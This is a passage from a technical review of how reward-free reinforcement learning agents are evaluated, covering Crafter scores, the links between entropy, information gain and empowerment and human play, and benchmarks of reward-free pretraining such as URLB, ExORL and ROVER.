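Even a well-chosen rule measures only where the agent has been. Keller and colleagues call state coverage a useful proxy but add that it doesn't specify what an agent should learn about its world.

### Achievements in Crafter

Achievements are things that somebody has listed as worth doing. Hafner drew up Crafter's list of 22 and intended it for agents trained with or without reward. Some are independent of each other, like drinking water and collecting a sapling, while others form long chains. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal and iron as well as a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe made at a table.

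The *success rate* of an achievement is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks it at least once. Hafner combines the 22 rates, written sᵢ, into one score:

S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

The formula averages the unlock rates on a logarithmic scale, which favours agents that do many different things. Suppose there were only two achievements. An agent that always unlocks one and never the other has rates of 100% and 0%, so it scores √(101 × 1) − 1, or about 9. An agent that unlocks each of them half the time has the same ordinary average, 50%, but scores √(51 × 51) − 1, which is 50.

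Hafner's reason is that collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of none is a real advance, while collecting wood in 95% instead of 90% is not. With 22 achievements, the diamond improvement would raise S + 1 by 3.2% and the wood improvement by 0.24%. The score also suits curious agents, which may do something a few times and then stop, because the success rates cover all of training and so include those early successes.

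The 1 inside the logarithm prevents a single zero rate from reducing the whole score to zero. How strongly the formula favours breadth depends on this 1 and on the use of percentages. If the rates were fractions, the same formula would give the two agents in the example 0.41 and 0.50, which are much closer than 9 and 50.

### How reward-free agents did

Hafner tested two reward-free agents, training each one ten times for a million steps. One used random network distillation, and the other, Plan2Explore, used a world model to seek out states where it expected to gain information. The table compares some of their success rates, in per cent, with those of random actions and of five human experts who played 100 games between them.

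| Achievement | Random actions | Random network distillation | Plan2Explore | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 73.0 |
| Collect sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 67.0 |
| Place plant | 44.6 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 100.0 |
| Collect drink | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 92.0 |
| Place table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 100.0 |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
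| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 |
| **Crafter score** | **1.6** | **2.0** | **2.1** | **50.5** |

Both reward-free agents had slightly higher Crafter scores than random actions. The best agent Hafner trained with reward scored 10.0. The reward-free agents did get further along the chains than random actions, and very occasionally collected coal.

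The order changes if one adds up the same 22 success rates to get the average number of achievements per episode. That average is 2.28 for random actions, 2.08 for Plan2Explore and 1.90 for random network distillation. Random actions come first because of a single achievement, waking up, which an agent can unlock by choosing the sleep action and surviving until it wakes. Without that achievement, the order reverses, with averages of 1.34 for random actions, 1.60 for Plan2Explore and 1.82 for random network distillation.

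Another measure is the game's own reward, which adds one point for each achievement unlocked in an episode and adjusts slightly for health gained or lost. Over the last 100,000 steps of training, random actions and Plan2Explore both averaged 2.1, and random network distillation averaged 0.7. Hafner considers the score more meaningful than this reward for reward-free agents because the score includes their early successes. That is a good argument for using it to measure what an agent discovered, but measuring what the final policy can do would require something else.

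Some measures also separate variety from consistency. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) reports both the average share of achievements unlocked per episode and the share unlocked at least once across all episodes. It also scores breadth and depth separately.

### Where they stand now

The scoreboard on PyPI's *Crafter* page still lists only random actions and Hafner's two agents in its reward-free category. Among agents trained with reward on the same budget, the best scores 21.8, but it also uses knowledge of how the game's rewards are structured. The best without such knowledge scores 19.4. Recent reward-free work has mostly moved to Craftax-Classic, the fast version of Crafter, and to much longer training.

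Ji and colleagues report that their agent unlocks 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode in Craftax-Classic, compared with about 5.5 for C-TeC. Mohamed and colleagues had found that C-TeC did better than random network distillation, inverse-dynamics curiosity and an episodic count-based method.

This is much higher than the two achievements per episode of 2021, but the conditions were very different. The newer agents trained for a billion steps, a thousand times Hafner's budget. Hafner had limited the budget because a larger one would turn the benchmark into a comparison of computing resources. The newer agents also received a list of 1,345 numbers describing their inventory and surroundings, so they didn't have to learn to interpret images. Comparing Ji and colleagues' agent with C-TeC is more informative because both had the same amount of training.

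Achievements per episode can't be converted into a Crafter score. An agent that unlocks the same seven achievements in every episode and no others has a Crafter score of about 3, while one that averages seven by unlocking all 22 equally often has a score of about 32.

Ji and colleagues' agent maximises empowerment over its inventory, meaning that it seeks situations from which its skills can lead to many different collections of items. They left out health, hunger and thirst because they didn't want it to learn, for example, a skill for losing health. This is sensible, but 16 of the 22 achievements consist of collecting, making or placing an item, and so change the inventory. Their choice therefore directed the agent towards most of the achievements, even though it was never rewarded for them.

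Achievement counts can also miss impressive behaviour. Early in training, the same agent built a sort of house out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. The list has entries for placing a plant and placing a table, but none for shelter, so the house earns no more than placing one of each would. Hafner saw an agent trained with reward for 50 million steps dig tunnels, build bridges and close off caves to keep zombies out. Researchers learned of these behaviours by watching the agents play.

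### Games with a poor score or none

NetHack is a dungeon game with very many items and monsters and a new layout each time. Its score includes points for killing monsters and picking up gold, so a player can earn a respectable score on the upper floors without getting closer to winning. Hafner notes that the original NetHack experiments took a billion steps because agents need so much knowledge specific to the game.

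BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, replaces NetHack's score with a measure of progression based on records of human play. It scores an agent on the dungeon level and experience level it has reached, using the human games to estimate how likely a player who gets that far is to win. However, people who reach a deep level have usually gathered good equipment on the way, while an agent that runs down every staircase arrives with almost nothing, so its chance of winning is much lower than the estimate.

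Pokémon Red, a role-playing game, has no score, but its memory contains *event flags*, which the game switches on when something happens in the story, such as the player receiving an item or defeating a trainer. The programmers added them to keep track of the plot, and researchers can count them to see how far an agent has got. Optional battles have flags too, so an agent that fights every minor trainer along a road can get a higher count than one that goes straight to an important opponent. Exploring an area with no story events adds no flags. Some projects also reward their agents for each new flag, which makes the flags an extrinsic reward.

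ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. This resembles reward-free exploration, but each game has a goal that its designers chose. The benchmark counts completed levels and compares how many actions the player took with how many people needed.

The test measures whether a system can find a goal and reach it efficiently, whatever rewards the system was trained on. A language model trained on thousands of extrinsic rewards can take it. An agent trained on curiosity alone could visit every reachable position in a game's first level except the one that finishes the level, and still score zero.

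## Do entropy, information gain and empowerment track good play?

Counting rooms or tools requires someone who knows the game. Entropy, information gain and empowerment are more general, because a program can calculate them from any record of what an agent saw and did. To test whether they rise when an agent plays better, researchers have compared them with game scores, recordings of human players and achievements in Crafter.

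### Calculating the objectives afterwards

Matusch and colleagues trained a set of agents once, stored everything the agents experienced, and calculated each objective from the stored data. This takes much less computation than the usual approach, which is to train a new agent on each new objective in every game.

The study used seven agents in three Atari games, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one learned from the score with PPO. Two others used random network distillation, and the last two used inverse-dynamics curiosity. In each of these pairs, one agent trained on intrinsic reward alone and the other on intrinsic reward plus the score. Every agent played 100 million frames of each game. All but the two inverse-dynamics curiosity agents also played 12 million frames of a Minecraft task that gives reward for collecting wood. In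 total, there were 26 pairs of agent and game and about 2.1 billion steps.

The group reduced every screen to an 8-by-8 image, so that images would repeat, and counted how often each image and action led to each next image. They computed all three objectives from these counts.

*Input entropy* is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the agent's time spent seeing image i. An agent that divides its time equally between four images has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. An agent that spends 97% of its time on one image and 1% on each of the other three has an entropy of about 0.17.

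To calculate *information gain*, the program starts by treating every image as equally likely to follow each combination of image and action. It then updates these probabilities with the transitions in the table and adds up the change in uncertainty over all combinations. Each distinct transition counts only once, because Matusch and colleagues reasoned that the games are nearly deterministic and repeating a transition teaches the agent little.

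*Empowerment* here is the average information an action carries about the next image, given the current image. It depends on the actions the agent actually took, whereas when empowerment is used as a reward, it is defined as the maximum over all ways of choosing actions.

The group also measured *human similarity*, which is the number of images that both the agent and the human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. If the players saw four images and the agent saw ten, including three of the players' four, there are eleven different images in total and the similarity is 3/11, or 0.27. The measure does not depend on the order of the images, how often each one appeared or which buttons anyone pressed.

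### What they found

The table gives the correlations across all 26 pairs. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

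All three objectives correlated more strongly with human similarity than with the score. Entropy and information gain also correlated more strongly with human similarity than the score did. Their correlation with each other was 0.95, so they measured almost the same thing, while empowerment was more distinct. Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives over task rewards for designing agents that behave like human players.

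Each combined figure is an average of the correlations within the four games, weighted by the number of agents, and these averages hide large differences between games. Entropy correlated strongly with reward in Breakout (0.85) and Minecraft (0.98) but weakly in Seaquest (0.28) and Montezuma's Revenge (0.19), for a weighted average of 0.54.

Matusch and colleagues describe the correlations within single games as not statistically significant, because each rests on five or seven agents. With seven agents, a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level by the standard test. The 0.85 in Breakout would meet that threshold, but the figures for Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge are far below it. The combined correlations are also significant at the 5% level, but the one between empowerment and reward is only just above the threshold of about 0.39 for 26 independent pairs.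 The pairs aren't independent, however, because the same few agents appear in every game.

### How much depends on the agent that does nothing

An agent that never acts sees few images, learns little, has no influence and scores no points. It comes last on every measure, which makes the measures look related even if they rank all the other agents differently.

Matusch and colleagues published every objective's value for every agent, so the correlations are easy to recalculate without this agent. The six-agent figures below come from that recalculation and aren't in their paper.

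| Game | Entropy and reward, all seven agents | Entropy and reward, six agents | Entropy and human similarity, all seven agents | Entropy and human similarity, six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained with random network distillation alone had the highest entropy, 8.44, and earned 0.22 points per step. The agent trained with the same method plus the game score had an entropy of 7.49 and earned 4.24 points per step. The agent trained on curiosity about prediction errors had the second-highest entropy, 7.91, and earned no points. With only six agents, the correlation of −0.12 between entropy and score is indistinguishable from zero, so these results give no evidence that entropy tracks the score or harms play in this game.

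Leaving out the inactive agent lowers the other two objectives' correlations with human similarity even more. Averaged over the three Atari games, the correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.49 for information gain and from 0.64 to −0.29 for empowerment.

It makes sense to include a do-nothing agent, because a measure that couldn't distinguish it from an active one would be useless. But this is an easy test. Someone who develops exploration methods wants to know which of several active agents is better, and only the Breakout result helps much with that.

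### When almost every image is new

In Minecraft, the agent that acted at random had the highest entropy and information gain. Matusch and colleagues suggest this is because turning the camera at random produces many different images.

An agent that sees 12 million frames can have an entropy of at most ln 12,000,000, or 16.30, which it would reach if no image ever repeated. The random agent's entropy was 16.23. Nearly every image was unique even after being reduced to 64 coarse pixels, so a better agent could hardly have scored higher. Random network distillation without the score had the lowest entropy of the four active agents but the highest reward and human similarity.

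The same problem lowers empowerment instead. If an image appears only once, the table contains only one action for it, so there is no way to tell what difference another action would have made, and the image adds zero to the average. As a result, the random agent had the lowest empowerment of the active agents in Minecraft. It had the highest in Breakout, where images repeat more and nearly every action moves the paddle.

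The results for information gain also depend on the formula used. When Matusch and colleagues counted each transition only once, information gain had a correlation of 0.79 with human similarity and 0.49 with reward. Counting repeated transitions in full changed these to −0.36 and −0.44, which would have suggested the opposite conclusion. Two other versions, in which repeats count for less and less, gave 0.84 with human similarity. They preferred to count each transition once because they found it "more effective", and they conjecture that this is because the games are nearly deterministic.

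### High entropy and few successes

A newer experiment separates entropy from success among agents that are all trying to explore. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, trained agents on intrinsic rewards alone in three MiniGrid tasks, each with and without a source of random noise. Their method, CIG, rewards disagreement between several forward models but subtracts any disagreement that earlier steps in the same imagined sequence already account for. They compared how evenly each agent spread its visits over the grid late in training with how often it had completed the task by the end.

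An agent rewarded for novelty within each episode had the highest or nearly the highest entropy in five of the six conditions, but was among the least successful in all six. APT, which optimizes directly for high entropy, succeeded most often in the noise-free version of one task, where the agent has to reach many widely spaced objects. With noise added, APT still had the highest entropy but almost never succeeded. CIG had lower entropy than both but succeeded most often in the other five conditions.

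Joseph and colleagues conclude that reducing uncertainty about how the environment works predicts success better than broad coverage does. They were comparing their own method with its rivals. Their entropy measure also counts only the squares an agent visited, so picking up a key or opening a door adds nothing to it. A measure that included the state of the doors and keys might have predicted success much better.

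### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

Human players offer a different test, since their behaviour doesn't come from an intrinsic reward that a researcher wrote. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues compared 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and several kinds of agent in Crafter. People watched a short video about the controller, then played for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective or visible score. The researchers made the game slightly easier by lengthening the daylight and removing five advanced actions.

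The group trained three kinds of agent, 13 of each, and added a random baseline. Each trained agent played for a million steps. The first kind used APT. The second used NovelD, which gives a large reward at the border between familiar and unfamiliar regions. The group treats this as a reward for information gain. The third kind received an extrinsic reward for achievements and health.

They scored exploration in five ways. The first two are the share of achievements unlocked per episode and the share unlocked over the whole session. *Breadth* counts achievements level by level through the tree of prerequisites and stops after the first incomplete level. *Depth* is the furthest level the player reached. The fifth is the average share of the map visited per episode.

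Adults did better on all five scores than the agents trained on intrinsic reward, and better than the children on all but breadth. Some agents eventually reached scores similar to people's, but needed over 100 times as many interactions with the game. According to the version published in PNAS in November 2026, the NovelD agents did about as well as the children except on map coverage.

To calculate the three objectives, Lidayan and colleagues described each situation by what the player was facing, what was in the inventory, and whether health, food or another status level had just gone up. They left out ordinary movement. Two views of the same forest therefore count as the same situation if the player is facing a tree and carrying the same things in both, which avoids the Minecraft problem.

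Both adults and children had higher achievement scores when their entropy and empowerment were higher. The study's 2025 preprint found no significant correlation between information gain and people's scores. The PNAS version, using the same formula and the same description of situations, reports one for adults but still not for children. The finding about entropy and empowerment is more secure because it appears in both versions and both age groups.

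Some of that agreement is built into the measurements. Collecting coal for the first time unlocks an achievement and also gives the player an inventory they have never had, which adds to entropy by definition. The correlations may be evidence of what people seek, but they would also appear if people just wanted to make tools and didn't care about entropy.

Measured entropy can depend heavily on how states are described. The APT agents were trained on an entropy reward, but Lidayan and colleagues found that they had lower entropy than the other trained agents. One likely reason is that APT measured distances between its own learned features, while the researchers measured entropy over inventories and the objects agents faced, and an agent can see many different landscapes without changing what it carries.

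### Why the studies disagree about information gain

Matusch and colleagues found that information gain correlated well with human similarity, and better than empowerment did. In Crafter, information gain was the weakest of the three measures. Much of this difference may come from how the two groups did their calculations.

Lidayan and colleagues gave a player credit of ln(1 + N) for taking an action N times in the same situation. They divided the growth in this credit during each episode by the number of transitions in that episode, then averaged the results across episodes. If a player tries 100 different things once each in the first episode, the average gain is ln 2, or 0.69. If the player then repeats 80 of them and tries 20 new ones in a second episode, the average gain for that episode is 0.46. The overall score drops to 0.58, although the player has now tried 120 different things.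 A player who quit after the first episode would therefore score higher despite having learned less.

The formula in the Atari study adds up information over an agent's lifetime, so new discoveries can only increase the total. Every agent played the same number of frames of a given game.

With empowerment, the two groups did the reverse. Matusch and colleagues averaged it over transitions, while Lidayan and colleagues used the transitions the player had experienced to calculate the largest possible influence in each situation, then added up the results. A player who finds ten situations with one bit of influence each gets ten bits, compared with one bit for a player who finds only one. The total tends to grow as the player discovers more controllable situations, so it is partly another measure of variety. In each study, the summed objective did better than the averaged one, so it is hard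 to say whether information gain or empowerment is the better guide.

Lidayan and colleagues proposed that agents should seek variety early and control later, because they saw entropy rise quickly and level off during play while empowerment rose steadily. But the steady rise could be due to the way empowerment was summed as well as to what people were trying to do.

Other differences between the studies add to the disagreement:

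- **State description.** The Atari and Minecraft figures depend on everything visible on the screen. The Crafter figures depend on a short list of things that the researchers thought a player would notice and could control.
- **Population.** The Atari comparison includes an agent that did nothing, while everyone in the Crafter study was playing actively. The range of behaviour among 24 adults is much narrower, so correlations tend to be weaker.
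- **Target.** One study compared information gain with game scores and the images people saw, the other with achievements. An agent can learn a lot about a game while unlocking nothing.

Lidayan and colleagues suggest a further reason for the result in children. Most actions in Crafter have no effect in most situations, so a player can achieve high information gain by trying everything everywhere. Adults may have a better idea of which actions are worth trying. This would mean the children gathered information mainly about which actions don't work.

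### Empowerment over one goal and over many

Empowerment can also describe either what an agent could do or what it does. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) calls these *potential* and *effective* empowerment. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment and may be much lower.

Effective empowerment is an awkward measure of play in a game with one goal. A player who always makes the same move in the same position scores zero, because an observer can already predict the move from the position. If each position has a single best move, a perfect player therefore scores the same as an agent that does nothing. Random actions score higher, as long as they have visible effects. This may be part of why empowerment did worst in the Atari study.

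The situation is different when the player has many goals. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner measured effective empowerment from recorded text interactions, without using information about goals or rewards. However, the language models had been given goals. In one game they moved towards a randomly chosen square on a small grid, and in another they rearranged Tower of Hanoi disks into a randomly chosen configuration. A model that can do this has to choose different moves from the same position depending on the goal, so its actions carry information about where it will end up.

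Song and colleagues found that empowerment correlated strongly with average task performance across models and settings, including web browsing and tool use. They also cite a theoretical result that if rewards are spread evenly over all states, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum expected reward. In a single game, by contrast, rewards are concentrated in a few places that the designer chose. A measure could therefore predict average success across many tasks well even if it predicts Seaquest scores poorly.

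Estimating potential empowerment from stored behaviour is harder, because the agent that produced the data may never have tried the best available actions. Garg and colleagues handle this by training a new set of skills on the stored transitions, along with a model that predicts the states each skill would lead to. They train the skills to lead to futures that are as easy to tell apart as possible, and use the final degree of separation as the estimate. This requires no further interaction with the environment, but it relies on the model being right about actions that were rare in the data. They used the estimate to find promising places for later exploration, not to rank agents.

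### Is human play the right standard?

Resemblance to people is a sensible standard for an agent meant to behave like a person, such as a video game character. In *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022), Colbert and Saeedi point out that researchers often judge such characters only on task performance. Colbert and Saeedi instead built a statistical test that compares an agent's movements with those of human players, and checked that its results agreed with people's judgments of which behaviour looked human. Matusch and colleagues didn't check their measure this way, so nobody knows whether an agent with a high image overlap would look human to an observer.

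One weakness of image overlap as a measure of exploration is that it penalises an agent for going far beyond what people did in a short recording. The human recordings contain about 250,000 frames for each Atari game, while each agent played 100 million. If an agent saw everything the players saw and ten million different images in all, its similarity could be at most 0.025, and seeing another ten million would halve that limit. The highest value in the study was only 0.035, in Breakout.

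Overlap and entropy are also calculated from the same list of images, while task reward is not. An agent stuck on one screen will have low overlap and low entropy, and an agent that reaches more places has more chances to see something a person saw. This would make entropy correlate better with human similarity than with task reward even if entropy captured nothing specifically human. When Matusch and colleagues instead measured human similarity by comparing how often each image appeared, its correlation with entropy fell from 0.89 to 0.77 and its correlation with task reward fell from 0.67 to 0.26.

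Matusch and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what instructions the recorded players received. If the players were told to get a high score, similarity to their play would partly measure reward-seeking.

The Crafter study avoids this by giving people no objective, but people may set their own. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough during play to be included, those who more often stated goals, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8). Most of the children and just over half of the adults had played Minecraft, so they already knew that trees give wood and wood makes tools. A newly trained agent has none of this knowledge, so a gap between its exploration and theirs could come from a worse intrinsic reward or from having to learn what wood is for.

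*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the further question of which people to copy, and suggests that it is easier to rule out behaviour that is clearly not human than to define behaviour that is. Among the more proficient Crafter players, some built on what they already had and others tried many unrelated things. An agent that closely followed either style would look less human when compared with a player who had chosen the other.

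## Does reward-free training help with later tasks?

A reward-free agent can be judged by whether what it learned is useful, rather than by whether it plays like a person. The experimenter trains the agent without reward, then reveals a task and measures the agent's return on it. This test suits one practical aim of reward-free training, which is to explore an environment once and reuse the results for many tasks.

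Researchers commonly report either the return after a fixed amount of practice on the task or the number of steps needed to reach a fixed return. These measures can favor different agents. Suppose agent A has 300 points after 20,000 steps and 320 after 100,000, while agent B takes 60,000 steps to reach 300 but has 500 after 100,000. A reaches 300 points three times as fast, but B has a much higher return after 100,000 steps. Keller and colleagues found a similar split with a simulated walker, where inverse-dynamics curiosity saved the most practice but random network distillation gave the highest return after 200,000 steps.

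The result also depends on what the agent keeps once the experimenter reveals the task.

| Type of test | What carries over | What happens after the reward is known |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The policy | It continues training on the new reward |
| Few-shot adaptation | Usually a world model, sometimes a policy | The agent gets a small amount of practice on the task |
| Zero-shot control | A world model or a large family of policies | The agent gets no practice on the task |
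| Data transfer | Only the recorded experience | A new agent learns the task from the recordings |

An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it may collect excellent data but end up with a policy that is a poor starting point for other tasks.

### The benchmark of 2021

By 2021 researchers had developed many reward-free methods but had tested them on different tasks with different learning algorithms. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common protocol, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark.

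In the first phase, the agent controls a simulated body for up to two million steps and learns only from its intrinsic reward. The researchers save copies of the agent after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million steps. In the second phase, each copy has 100,000 steps to learn a task from an extrinsic reward. It keeps its network weights but loses its stored experience.

There are three bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker must stand, walk, run or flip; a four-legged robot must stand, walk, run or jump; and a robot arm must reach one of four targets. Laskin and colleagues tested eight methods, including inverse-dynamics curiosity, disagreement, random network distillation, APT and DIAYN. All eight used the same underlying learning algorithm and differed only in their intrinsic reward. Each learned both from images and from body-state inputs (exact measurements such as positions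 and speeds).

A score of 100% meant matching an agent that had trained on the task itself for two million steps. The best methods reached 40% to 70%. With body-state inputs, most methods did no better than a network with random initial weights that got the same 100,000 steps of practice. Pretraining helped more with images, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning to interpret them.

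The most disappointing result was that longer pretraining often didn't help. Laskin and colleagues made 18 comparisons, each for one family of methods, one body and one type of input. In nine of them, the results after fine-tuning stayed flat or got worse as the reward-free phase grew longer. This is a serious problem because the main appeal of reward-free training is that experience is supposed to be easy to collect in large amounts.

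### Keeping the data instead of the policy

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) discarded the pretrained policy and kept only the data it had collected. Their procedure, ExORL, starts with a reward-free agent that collects a million transitions. The researchers then calculate the reward each transition would have earned on some task. A new agent learns the task from these labelled transitions, without acting in the environment. By changing the labels, researchers can use the same walker data to train agents to stand, walk or run.

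Yarats and colleagues collected data with the eight methods from the 2021 benchmark and with random actions, then trained five kinds of learner on it. An agent that learns from recordings can't try actions out, so it may overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data. Three of the five learners guard against this, for example by staying close to the recorded actions. That works well if the recordings come from an agent that was good at the task, but a curious agent wasn't attempting the task. TD3, a standard algorithm without such a safeguard, usually did best.

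Yarats and colleagues compared data from a reward-free agent with data from an agent trained to make the walker stand. Averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping, TD3 scored 106% higher when trained on the reward-free data. The comparison somewhat favours reward-free data, since an agent trained only to stand is unlikely to collect much data that is useful for running. On new tasks, a data set with 25% reward-free data was almost as good as one that was entirely reward-free.

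More data generally helped too. When Yarats and colleagues increased the dataset from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, walking and running improved with every collection method. In the 2021 benchmark, which used the same eight methods, fine-tuned policies often did not improve with a longer reward-free phase. Extending that phase can evidently produce better data without a better policy.

The data from random actions also improved with more steps, so learning to walk may not require much deliberate exploration. On the robot arm, random actions even did better than all eight intrinsic rewards. The curious agents moved the arm outside its workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point.

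Data transfer requires a reward that researchers can calculate from a recording. This is easy if the task is to keep a robot's torso above a certain height, but impossible if the reward is a person's reaction, which nobody can observe until the robot has done something.

### A policy that keeps visiting everything

In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) address tasks where the agent discovers the reward only by reaching it, so the pretrained policy has to be useful in itself. They observe that an agent may visit every room during training and still finish with a policy that stays in one room. As the intrinsic reward for familiar rooms fades, the policy moves on and may forget how to cover them. This could explain why longer pretraining so often failed to help in 2021.

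Their method, ROVER, scores a policy by how evenly it spreads its own time. If d(x) is the share of time the policy spends in state x, with later steps counting for less, ROVER minimises

J = Σ d(x)²

In a building with four rooms, a policy that stays in one room scores 1, one that splits its time evenly between two rooms scores 0.5, and one that splits it evenly among all four scores 0.25. Rooms that only earlier versions of the policy visited don't count. For images, ROVER also accounts for how similar each pair of states is in a learned feature space, so spreading time over nearly identical views doesn't lower the score much.

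ROVER estimates d with a learned model of the environment. If an action is unlike anything in the data, the model's prediction is close to zero, which the formula would treat as a low-cost destination. ROVER therefore assigns the unexplained part of a prediction to an imaginary "sink" state with its own cost. When Pratticò and colleagues let the model learn only from the latest batch of data, the policy kept covering earlier rooms only if the sink was included. With very large batches, exploration worked well even when they set the sink's cost to zero, so the sink seems to matter mainly when data are scarce.

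The tests used small grids of rooms and corridors with four possible moves. ROVER covered every position in fewer steps than the methods it was compared with, and its final policy could cover the whole grid again in about a tenth of the steps. In a grid with 109 positions, pretraining took about 7,800 steps to reach a policy that visited at least 95% of them within 20 episodes. Learners that started from this policy found distant goals much faster. When the reward gave the distance to the goal at every step, the pretrained policy offered no significant advantage, because learners could already tell whether they were getting closer.

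Pratticò and colleagues designed these grids to produce the failure that ROVER is meant to fix, so the tests don't measure how common that failure is elsewhere. Their data-transfer test gave a less clear result. With CQL, one of the cautious learners from the ExORL study, agents reached a goal in the farthest of five rooms only when trained on ROVER's data. With DDPG, a simpler algorithm without that caution, data from a skill-discovery method gave better average returns on the two farthest goals, but the runs varied too much for the difference to be certain. CQL also did much better than DDPG on ROVER's data, so the advantage that incautious learners had in ExORL doesn't hold everywhere.

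### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards and one world model

Keller and colleagues tested their 24 intrinsic rewards (nine curiosity, four entropy and eleven competency) in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policies on sequences the model generates. In their set-up, an intrinsic reward affects the world model only by determining what experience the agent collects.

The study used three ways of learning the model's representation of its observations:

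- *Reconstruction*, the standard DreamerV3 method, trains the model to reproduce the current observation.
- *Next-embedding prediction* trains it to predict the features of the next observation.
- *Redundancy reduction* trains it to match the features of the current observation while keeping those features from duplicating one another.

For the zero-shot tests, the program recorded the task reward while the agent explored, but did not use it to train the exploration policy or the world model. A separate network learned to predict this reward, and a task policy trained on its predictions inside the world model. The tests were therefore "zero-shot" in that the agent had not practised the task, although training did use recorded task rewards. If the agent never found a reward while exploring, the network had no example of one to learn from.

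After a million steps of exploration with body-state inputs, agents using many of the intrinsic rewards matched agents trained on the task itself across the 25 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite. In Craftax-Classic, with image inputs and five million steps, the agent using the best intrinsic reward reached 51% of the task-trained agent's return. That reward was one of the simplest, prediction error in the world model's features. Many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks did no better than random exploration in Craftax-Classic.

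Keller and colleagues attribute the drop to Craftax's long chains of prerequisites, which require more planning and memory than keeping a body moving. Having to learn from images doesn't explain the drop, since zero-shot control from images worked well for the walker.

Results in the robot kitchen varied by task. Agents trained with random network distillation opened the microwave every time, but no intrinsic reward led to success with the hinged cabinet. Only Proto-RL, an entropy method that extends APT by grouping stored observations into clusters, succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts. The researchers didn't run all the methods with the same version of their code, so they don't treat these results as a precise ranking.

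### How much practice does pretraining save?

In the few-shot tests, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the task policy and reward predictor with untrained ones. They trained the new policy and predictor for 5,000 updates without changing the world model. The agent then practised the task, and the world model resumed learning.

The best result in Craftax came from Never Give Up, which combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice, the pretrained agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. Training from scratch took about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, about six times as many.

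This factor leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, learning one task would take 5.5 million steps with pretraining and 3.1 million with ordinary training. If a second task in the same world benefited equally, the totals would be nearly equal, at 6.0 million steps with pretraining and 6.2 million without. The factor is also approximate, because the pretrained agent's score comes from tests in which it always took its top-rated action, while the from-scratch agent chose its actions partly at random.

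Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up does well because its memory of the current episode complements the world model's memory. That is plausible, but in their version the exploring policy trains on imagined sequences of only 15 steps, and the episodic memory covers just those steps. Making an iron pickaxe takes far longer.

More elaborate rewards weren't reliably better. The table shows how much pretraining raised the return over training from scratch, as a percentage of a fully task-trained agent's return. Each figure is an average over nine settings.

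| Simpler reward | Gain | More elaborate relatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | 17.7% | Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 12.8% |
| | | C-TeC | 0.8% |
| Disagreement | 19.8% | MAX, another measure of disagreement | 18.0% |
| | | CIG | 10.7% |
| Random network distillation | 20.1% | Never Give Up | 23.8% |
| APT-style | −1.7% | Proto-RL | 25.8% |

C-TeC explored more widely than APT and random network distillation in Mohamed and colleagues' tests, but it adds almost nothing here. One possible reason is that broad coverage doesn't guarantee a useful world model. Another is that the two groups used different versions of C-TeC. For example, Keller and colleagues picked later states with a discount factor of 0.99, while the original Craftax experiments used 0.3.

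Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall, although Proto-RL, an entropy method, has the highest average in the table. They ranked the methods in six settings and compared the families by averaging the best four methods from each, chosen after seeing the results. This excluded the weakest five of the nine curiosity methods and the weakest seven of the eleven competency methods, but none of the four entropy methods. The selection favored curiosity and competency, but competency still did worst, as it had in the 2021 benchmark.

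### When more training in imagination hurts

With a world model, an agent can train for any number of updates without acting in the environment. Keller and colleagues compared task policies that had trained for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates inside the model before practising the task. For the walker with image inputs, more updates improved both the zero-shot score and the score after practice.

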